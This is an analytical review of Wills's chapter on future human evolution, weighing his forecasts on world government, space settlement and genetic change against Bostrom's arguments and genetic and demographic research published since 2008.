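Wills predicts that a global organization with powers over nations, like a worldwide European Union, will "inevitably emerge". He reasons that repeated catastrophes will select against societies that pursue only their own interests or concentrate power in a few hands.

He gives no date, so the forecast can't have failed yet, but events since 2008 offer it little support. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, more than the editors' threshold for a global catastrophe. Many governments closed their borders and competed for vaccines. The pandemic agreement that the organization's members adopted in 2025 expressly denies it any authority to dictate national laws. The United Kingdom left the European Union, Wills's model, in 2020, although the remaining members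 bought vaccines together and borrowed jointly on a large scale during the pandemic. The pandemic shows that a very large disaster can pass without governments giving up much power, though Wills had in mind a series of catastrophes rather than a single one.

A deeper problem with the argument from selection is that selection needs competitors, and there is only one world. Countries do compete, but one that cuts its use of a shared resource bears the whole loss while everyone enjoys the benefit. The judge Richard Posner makes this point in his chapter. As Bostrom and Cirkovic summarize it, poorer countries may wait for richer ones to act, while richer ones hold back because they don't want to reward free riders. Competition between countries could therefore favour the selfishness that Wills expects it to eliminate.

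Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, makes the forecast more carefully. He thinks a series of cataclysms might speed up political integration by exposing the disadvantages of a divided world, and he notes that human cooperation has grown in scale over the long run. He says that if this trend continues, it leads to a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. A singleton could be a government, a stable alliance or a shared moral code.

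Wills doesn't discuss the danger that a world government might become tyrannical, but the volume's last chapter, on totalitarianism, does. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* describes the chapter's "uncomfortable tradeoffs" between the benefits of world government and the harm it might cause, and adds that would-be totalitarians have reason to exaggerate threats. This incentive is a serious objection if catastrophes are what persuade people to accept a world government.

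### Settling other planets

In the remaining scenario, people colonize planets around other stars, which would isolate populations far more thoroughly than a collapse on Earth would. Wills predicts an "explosive Darwinian adaptive radiation" of humans and the plants and animals they take with them, like that of the finches and tortoises of the Galápagos. This is biologically plausible because founding populations would be small, conditions would differ from planet to planet, and distance would stop gene flow. He suggests that after 10,000 or 100,000 years, no single environmental disaster could kill everyone.

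Some of the astronomy is muddled. Wills describes the smallest planet yet found outside the solar system as a companion of the star Gliese 581, with about five times the Earth's mass and probably water on its surface. But the paper he cites, *Discovery of a cool planet of 5.5 Earth masses through gravitational microlensing*, reports a different planet, thousands of light years away, which astronomers detected when its gravity briefly magnified the light of a more distant star. The Gliese 581 planet is only about 20 light years away, and astronomers found it in 2007 from the wobble of its star. Wills or an editor probably confused the two because their masses were similar. Later calculations suggested that the Gliese 581 planet is too hot for liquid water.

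Wills correctly predicted that astronomers would soon find Earth-sized planets, and the Kepler telescope had done so by 2011. But at the speed of Voyager 1, about 17 kilometres per second, a spacecraft would take roughly 75,000 years to reach the nearest star and about 360,000 to reach Gliese 581. Interstellar settlement within Wills's 100,000 years would require ships that were far faster and could keep people alive for the journey, and he discusses neither problem.

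Wills acknowledges that scattering the species might create new dangers, and asks whether its descendants would "still recognize each other as human" or fall into pointless conflict. Later writers have treated this as a reason not to colonize space. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures* that colonists would diverge in biology, values and technology, and that distances would be too great for any central authority to keep the peace. Each settlement might then have reason to fear the others and to strike first. The political scientist Daniel Deudney reached a similar conclusion in *Dark Skies* (2020), adding that the technology for moving large objects through space could also be used to direct asteroids at the Earth.

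But distance also makes war harder. An attack that takes centuries to arrive would bring its planners little benefit, and its target may have spread elsewhere by then. The danger is more plausible within the solar system, where rivals could reach each other in months, but people there could also trade, travel and have children together more easily.

### Unguided evolution as a danger

Wills sets aside intelligent machines and "more radical forms of technology-enabled human transformation", a large omission for forecasts that extend over 100,000 years. In the book's foreword, the astronomer Martin Rees predicts that humans will change faster than any earlier species, through deliberate or accidental modification as well as natural selection, and that a "post-human era" may be only centuries away.

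Bostrom treats such transformation as the main issue. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep producing things we value because it has done so in the past. In one of his scenarios, people copy their minds onto computers and save effort by outsourcing their arithmetic, conversation and eventually decisions to specialized programs. The most efficient arrangements multiply, and the result might be a rich and complex society in which nobody is conscious. In another, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work, because those that spend time on friendship, art or play lose out to those that don't.

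Bostrom wants a singleton because a single country could not prevent this. If it taxed the efficient, joyless minds and subsidized the others, it would become less productive than its rivals and eventually lose to them. Only an authority without outside competitors could sustain such a policy. For Wills, settling other planets protects the species against disaster, but in Bostrom's account, doing so without prior coordination could also create the uncontrolled competition he fears.

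Bostrom claims only that we have no strong reason to assume evolution won't go this way, not that it will. Much of the urgency in his argument comes from the speed of copying. A population of copied minds might double in days, whereas selection on human bodies works over generations of about 25 years. Without such minds, the competition would be slow enough to leave plenty of time for correction. Bostrom (2009) does agree with Wills about the present, writing that humans are still evolving, probably unusually fast, because our habitat has changed so much.

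### What the editors and reviewers made of the chapter

Bostrom and Cirkovic use the chapter to show that extinction is normal. Their introduction cites Adams's estimate that complex life on Earth has roughly another billion years, then notes that at least 99.9 per cent of all species are extinct. They give the Neanderthals and the "hobbits" (Homo floresiensis) as examples of intelligent species that have already died out, and conclude that "it would be naive to think it may not happen again". They then turn to Hughes on why the thought of cataclysm distorts people's judgement.

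Wills lists these extinctions too, but he mainly stresses how adaptable humans are. He ends the scenario of slow change by calling our ability to change our behaviour "our remarkable strength as a species". He also claims that highly intelligent hominins evolved independently more than once, in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. But these three lineages were close relatives whose common ancestors probably already made tools, so they are weak evidence about whether intelligence would evolve again from some other mammal that could replace us.

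The editors' lesson is true, but it doesn't say how large the risk is. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated a limit from the time humans have already survived. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is:

P = e^(−μt)

Our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of natural extinction were 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving that long would be only 10 per cent, and at 1 in 14,000 it would be about one in a million. The natural risk is therefore probably below the first figure and almost certainly below the second. This estimate might be biased, because only survivors can make it. But if natural extinction were very common, the few species that survived long enough to study their own past would typically do so early and see only a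 short history behind them.

The researchers checked this limit against extinct hominins. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the typical hominin species lasted about 970,000 years after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. These lifespans fit comfortably within the limit. The evidence that the editors found alarming is therefore fairly reassuring about natural hazards over the next few centuries.

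It is less reassuring about human-made risks, which the calculation doesn't cover. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our own lineage probably drove some other hominins extinct. The hobbits may have been among them, since the corrected date puts their disappearance at roughly the time modern humans were spreading through the region, but nobody has shown that modern humans were responsible. Present-day humans are much harder to eliminate than a population confined to one island. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

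Reviewers paid the chapter little attention. Baum's review of the book for *Risk Analysis* describes the chapter in one sentence and does not assess it. He calls biodiversity the most glaring omission from the risks the book covers, without mentioning that Wills had written about extinctions and the recovery of ecosystems. Bayesian Investor discusses the chapters on artificial intelligence, volcanoes, asteroids, climate, plagues and totalitarianism, but not this one.

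## Genetic and population pressures since 2008, compared with the chapter's forecasts

Most of Wills's scenarios lie too far ahead to check, but researchers can now compare his claims about genes and family size with data. Wills observed that birth control had given more people than ever a choice about having children, and that twin studies suggested age at first birth was substantially heritable. He could "only surmise" how selection on such choices would affect future evolution, but geneticists have since measured some of this selection.

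### Selection in living people

Byars, Ewbank and colleagues (2009), in *Natural Selection in a Contemporary Human Population*, used records from the Framingham Heart Study, which began following residents of a Massachusetts town in 1948. They measured how women's traits related to the number of children they had, estimated how heritable those traits were, and used both results to predict the traits of the next generation. They expected the women's descendants to be slightly shorter and heavier than they would be without evolution, with lower cholesterol and blood pressure, earlier first births and a later menopause. Stephen Stearns, a member of the team, told New Scientist that after ten generations of this selection the average woman would be about 2 centimetres shorter. *Are humans still evolving?* (2009), the announcement of the study, gives the sample as more than 2,000 women and places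 the predicted rates of change at the "medium-to-slow end" of those seen in other species.

These women lived in a rich country, so the study is directly relevant to Jones's claim. But it only predicts genetic change, and a small improvement in children's diets could easily hide a loss of 2 millimetres.

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, observed a change in the gene pool. They gave each person a polygenic score for years of education, which adds up the small estimated effects of many alleles. Among 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975, a score one standard deviation higher went with an average of 0.084 fewer children for women and 0.054 fewer for men. The difference came from very early births, and it disappeared when the team excluded children born to women aged 21 or younger.

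The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, or roughly 0.03 per generation. Kong and colleagues estimate that this lowers IQ by 0.04 points per decade. Because the score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, they also extrapolate to a loss of 0.30 points per decade, assuming that the alleles they couldn't measure affect family size and IQ in the same way as those they measured. The 0.30 figure is probably too high, because the score also partly reflects the homes people grew up in. In 2018 Kong and other colleagues found that alleles which parents carried but did not pass on still predicted their children's education, with an effect about 30 per cent as large as that of the alleles they did pass on.

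Selection favoured earlier births even before modern contraception. *The Biodemography of Fertility* describes a historical Canadian population in which the age at first birth fell by about three years over 140 years in response to selection. In today's rich countries, the average age at first birth has risen because education, work and contraception have changed behaviour much faster than selection can.

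The direction of selection also varies. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on education ran in opposite directions in men and women, as several Nordic studies had found. In Iceland, men with more schooling had slightly more children than other men with the same polygenic score for education, even though higher scores were associated with fewer children. Selection on the alleles associated with education can therefore differ from selection on the schooling people get.

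Mathieson, Day and colleagues (2023), in *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection*, searched the DNA of 785,604 people of European ancestry for alleles linked to family size or childlessness. They found 43. Each copy of an allele linked to family size changed the number of children a person had by only 0.012 to 0.025. If each copy added 0.02 children, 25 people with two copies would have 46 children between them, compared with 45 for 25 people with none. That is still an advantage of about 2 per cent for people with two copies, or about 1 per cent per copy, provided that the allele doesn't also affect survival to adulthood.

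The team then examined 54 regions where earlier studies had found past selection. Only one, containing the FADS genes, which help the body to make certain fats, was also linked to family size today. The favoured version has risen from under 10 per cent of Europeans' gene copies 10,000 years ago to between 60 and 75 per cent. Direct evidence that it is still rising is weak. Among British people born between 1938 and 1969, its estimated advantage was 1.2 per cent, with a range from −0.9 to 3.2. The allele for digesting milk in adulthood showed no sign of continuing selection. People are still evolving, but mostly not through the alleles that spread in the past, which weakens Wills's inference from past sweeps to present selection.

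One result fits Wills's idea of selection for varied minds. The alleles most strongly linked to family size lie in CADM2, a gene associated with risk-taking, where earlier research had found strong signs of long-term balancing selection. This doesn't establish the frequency-dependent selection he proposed, because nobody has shown that these alleles do better when rare.

### What ancient DNA adds

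Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years and from 6,438 modern people. For each of 9.7 million genetic variants, they tested whether when a person lived helped predict whether they carried the variant, after accounting for how closely everyone was related. Migration changes the pattern of relatedness, so a consistent trend that relatedness does not explain suggests selection.

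They found 479 separate places in the genome where the probability of selection exceeded 99 per cent, and they project that the true number is at least 3,800. This gives new support to part of Hawks and his colleagues' claim that recent selection was widespread. The typical strength of selection was 0.86 per cent, which would raise the frequency of an allele at 20 per cent by less than 0.2 of a percentage point in a generation. Selection in a consistent direction accounted for only about 2 per cent of all change in allele frequencies.

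The strongest signals of selection were concentrated in traits involving blood, immunity and inflammation, which supports Wills's emphasis on infectious disease. They were not especially common among alleles that affect behaviour, and the team found no sign of selection on alleles associated with brain volume. However, many alleles with tiny effects shifted together, raising the polygenic score for intelligence tests by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. Akbari and colleagues warn against reading this as selection for intelligence, because preliterate societies had no such tests and many of the same alleles also reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes.

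Ancient DNA provides little evidence about present-day selection. The main test assumes constant selection, and a recent halt would barely show in so long a trend, as with the ASPM variant. Selection can also reverse. An allele that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since fallen to about 3 per cent. The education score rose by 0.63 standard deviations in 10,000 years, but in Iceland it has recently been falling about 16 times as fast. At the Icelandic rate, the whole gain would disappear in about 630 years, though the comparison is rough because the two studies built their scores differently.

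There is less evidence from other regions. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested 7,244 people from Europe, Africa, the Americas, and East and South Asia, and found 31 signals of selection, many of them shared between regions. Changes in ancestry can also be mistaken for selection. According to *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations*, an apparent signal of selection on the FADS genes in Native Americans was largely an artefact.

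### Harmful mutations

If modern life has weakened selection, harmful alleles might accumulate. The geneticist Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, made this case in 1950 in *Our Load of Mutations*. He reasoned that a harmful mutation stays in the gene pool until it causes a carrier to die early or fail to reproduce. A mild mutation does less damage to each carrier than a severe one, but it passes through more carriers before it disappears, so the total damage is about the same. The genetic load, the loss of average fitness that harmful alleles cause, therefore depends mainly on how often they arise:

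L = 1 − e^(−U)

Here U is the average number of new harmful mutations per child. Muller feared that medicine would let these mutations build up until people spent much of their lives managing inherited weaknesses.

Wills replies that harmful alleles would accumulate only slowly even without selection. He is right about any single mild allele. Suppose mutation creates an allele in one of every 100,000 gene copies per generation, and each copy reduces a carrier's number of children by 1 per cent. Selection and mutation balance when the allele makes up one copy in 1,000. If selection then stopped, the allele would take 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, to double in frequency. But an allele that halved a carrier's number of children would start far rarer and double in two generations. Mild mutations also arise at thousands of places in the genome at once, and their effects add up.

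The geneticist Michael Lynch used this total to make a more pessimistic estimate. In *Mutation and Human Exceptionalism* (2016), he argued that relaxed selection could reduce people's baseline physical and mental condition by about 1 per cent per generation. He was especially concerned about the brain, because so many genes affect it.

In 2012, Peter Keightley estimated that each child has about 70 new mutations, of which about 2.2 are harmful, but he thought a detectable decline was unlikely in the foreseeable future. At 2.2 harmful mutations per child, Muller's formula gives a load of 89 per cent, which means a woman would need about 18 children for two to survive and reproduce. Humans have never had families of that average size, so selection must remove mutations more efficiently than the formula assumes. It could do so if people compete and those with the largest number of harmful mutations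 tend to lose, because one person's failure to reproduce then removes many mutations together.

This doesn't show that relaxing selection is harmless, but Lynch's figure also assumes that selection has relaxed a great deal. Miscarriage and infertility still remove harmful mutations in rich countries. In Iceland, the polygenic score for schizophrenia fell by about 0.008 standard deviations per decade among people born since 1940, so some harmful alleles are still becoming rarer. Those are mostly old, common alleles rather than the new mutations that worry Lynch, and nobody has yet measured the decline he predicts.

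Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, considered a different worry, that less intellectually able people might have more children. He listed these "dysgenic" pressures among possible "crunches", in which human life continues but never reaches its potential. He saw little cause for concern because IQ scores had been rising, parents might soon be able to choose their children's genes, and natural selection seemed too slow to matter before other developments overtook it.

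The Icelandic figures support his point about speed. Even the high estimate comes to 3 IQ points per century, while scores in many countries rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, an increase known as the Flynn effect. The rise has since reversed in some places. In Norway, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that scores had fallen among men born after the mid-1970s. The same fall appeared between older and younger brothers, so the cause was environmental rather than a change in which families had more children.

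### Could a genetic elite emerge?

Bostrom expected genetic engineering to overtake natural selection, but Wills doubted that it would create a "genetic elite", mainly because the gene pool is so large. Six billion people with 50,000 gene copies each carry 3 × 10¹⁴ copies in total, far too many for engineering to alter more than a tiny fraction.

This argument is a good reason to doubt that engineering will soon transform the whole species, but a weak reason to doubt that it could create an elite, because an elite includes only a few people. If 10,000 wealthy couples each had one child with both copies of ten genes altered, that would take only 200,000 changes, less than a billionth of the gene pool.

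Wills also cites an estimate that the narrow heritability of IQ may be as low as 0.34, and concludes that it would be hard to establish an elite through selection. By the breeder's equation, parents who average 15 points above the population would have children about 5 points above it:

R = 0.34 × 15 = 5.1

A heritability of 0.34 slows selection without preventing it. If every generation of a closed group chose parents 15 points above its own average, the group would gain about 25 points in five generations. That would take more than a century and require strict control over marriage, so Wills is right that breeding an elite would be impractical. But the heritability may be higher. Claire Haworth and colleagues, who combined data on 11,000 pairs of twins in 2010, estimated it at 0.41 in childhood and 0.66 by young adulthood. At 0.66, the group would gain nearly 10 points in one generation.

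Parents can now select among their own embryos instead. After in vitro fertilization, a laboratory can calculate a polygenic score for each embryo, and the parents can implant the one with the highest score. The expected gain is:

G = E × 15 × √(r² / 2)

E is how far the best embryo exceeds the average, in standard deviations; 15 is the standard deviation of IQ; and r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score explains. The formula divides by two because siblings differ less genetically than strangers do. With five embryos (E = 1.16) and a score that explains 4 per cent of the variation, the gain is about 2.5 points. Ehud Karavani and colleagues reached the same figure in 2019. Using a better score increases the gain more than adding embryos, which increases it only a little.

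In 2024 the Guardian reported that an American firm, Heliospect Genomics, was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos and claimed that selecting among them could produce a gain of more than six IQ points. Such a gain would hardly create a separate class of people, and it would shrink in later generations if the children married people whose parents hadn't used the service. But the price suggests that Wills was too confident that improvements would reach everyone.

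Editing embryos could produce larger changes. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose CCR5 gene he had tried to disable to protect them from HIV. A natural allele with this effect rose from 2 to 8 per cent in West Eurasia between about 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, according to Akbari and colleagues. A Chinese court sent He to prison, and Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in a 2020 survey that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing and none explicitly allowed it. A few American start-ups were nevertheless working towards it by late 2025. Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated in 2025 that editing about ten variants could greatly reduce a person's risk of some common diseases, assuming that researchers have identified the right variants and that the edits do no other harm. Wills's warning about dangerous side effects is a much better objection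 to editing than his count of gene copies.

He also expected surgeons to correct clearly harmful alleles, such as the sickle-cell allele, in the cells that produce eggs and sperm. Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease that British and American regulators approved in 2023, instead alters a patient's blood stem cells, so the patient's children don't inherit the change. It leaves the sickle-cell allele in place and switches on a substitute form of haemoglobin. Wills wrote that gene surgery would have to become extremely cheap to have a large effect on the gene pool, but Casgevy costs about $2.2 million per patient in the United States.

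### Population forecasts

Wills expected the demographic transition, a society's shift from high birth and death rates to low ones, to continue almost everywhere. He gave an average projection of nine billion people by 2050 and noted that some forecasts showed a slow decline after that. In 2024, the United Nations projected that the population would reach about 9.7 billion in 2050 and peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Its 2050 figure is about 700 million higher than the one Wills gave, mainly because fertility in sub-Saharan Africa has fallen more slowly than forecasters expected.

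His view that the transition is unlikely to reverse has held up better. In 2009 Mikko Myrskylä and colleagues reported that fertility had started to rise again in the most developed countries, but it later fell in many of them. In Finland it fell from 1.87 children per woman in 2010 to 1.26 in 2023.

China's experience also suggests that low fertility is hard to reverse. The government allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, yet the population began to shrink in 2022. Wills had credited the earlier one-child policy with speeding up China's demographic transition and helping to produce a 20-fold rise in income per person over 25 years. Inflation-adjusted World Bank figures show about an eightfold rise between 1980 and 2005. Most of the fall in fertility also came before the policy, from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three in 1979. Having fewer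 dependent children probably did help the economy grow. Wang Feng and Andrew Mason attributed about 15 per cent of China's growth between 1982 and 2000 to its changing age structure. But the one-child policy accounts for only part of that contribution, and market reforms explain much more of the growth.

Evolution poses a more basic challenge to Wills. If children of large families tend to have large families too, they will make up a growing share of each generation, and fertility should eventually recover. Bostrom raised this possibility in 2009. Jason Collins and Lionel Page added the effect to the United Nations' population model in 2019 and concluded that world population was unlikely to stabilize in the foreseeable future.

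Suppose, for example, that a tenth of a population has three children per couple, the rest have 1.5, and all children have families the same size as their parents'. The population shrinks by 28 per cent over three generations, then begins to grow because the high-fertility group's share keeps rising. By the fourth generation, that group makes up 64 per cent of the population.

Samuel Arenberg and colleagues replied in 2022 that passing on high fertility is not enough to make a group grow. More children must also stay in the group than are needed to replace their parents. If a third of the children in the example adopted the majority's habits, two of each couple's three would remain, and the group would stop growing. High-fertility groups may also start having fewer children.

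Some groups, such as the Amish of North America, do meet the condition. The Amish have large families, keep most of their children in the community, and have been doubling in number about every 20 years, to roughly 400,000. At that rate they would outnumber the world's present population in about 300 years, which is a good reason to doubt that the rate will last. Before then they would run out of cheap farmland and have to change how they live.

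Genes are likely to change fertility more slowly than culture does. Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated in 2015 that common alleles explain about 10 per cent of the variation in women's number of children. If the average is 1.6 and the variance is also 1.6, parents counted once for each child have on average one child more than the population as a whole. The breeder's equation then gives a rise of 0.1 children per generation, so fertility would take five generations, or about 150 years, to climb from 1.6 to 2.1. This assumes that the same alleles keep raising fertility throughout that period. But contraception, schooling and the cost of housing can all change within one generation, and alleles that lead to large families under one set of conditions may have no effect under another.
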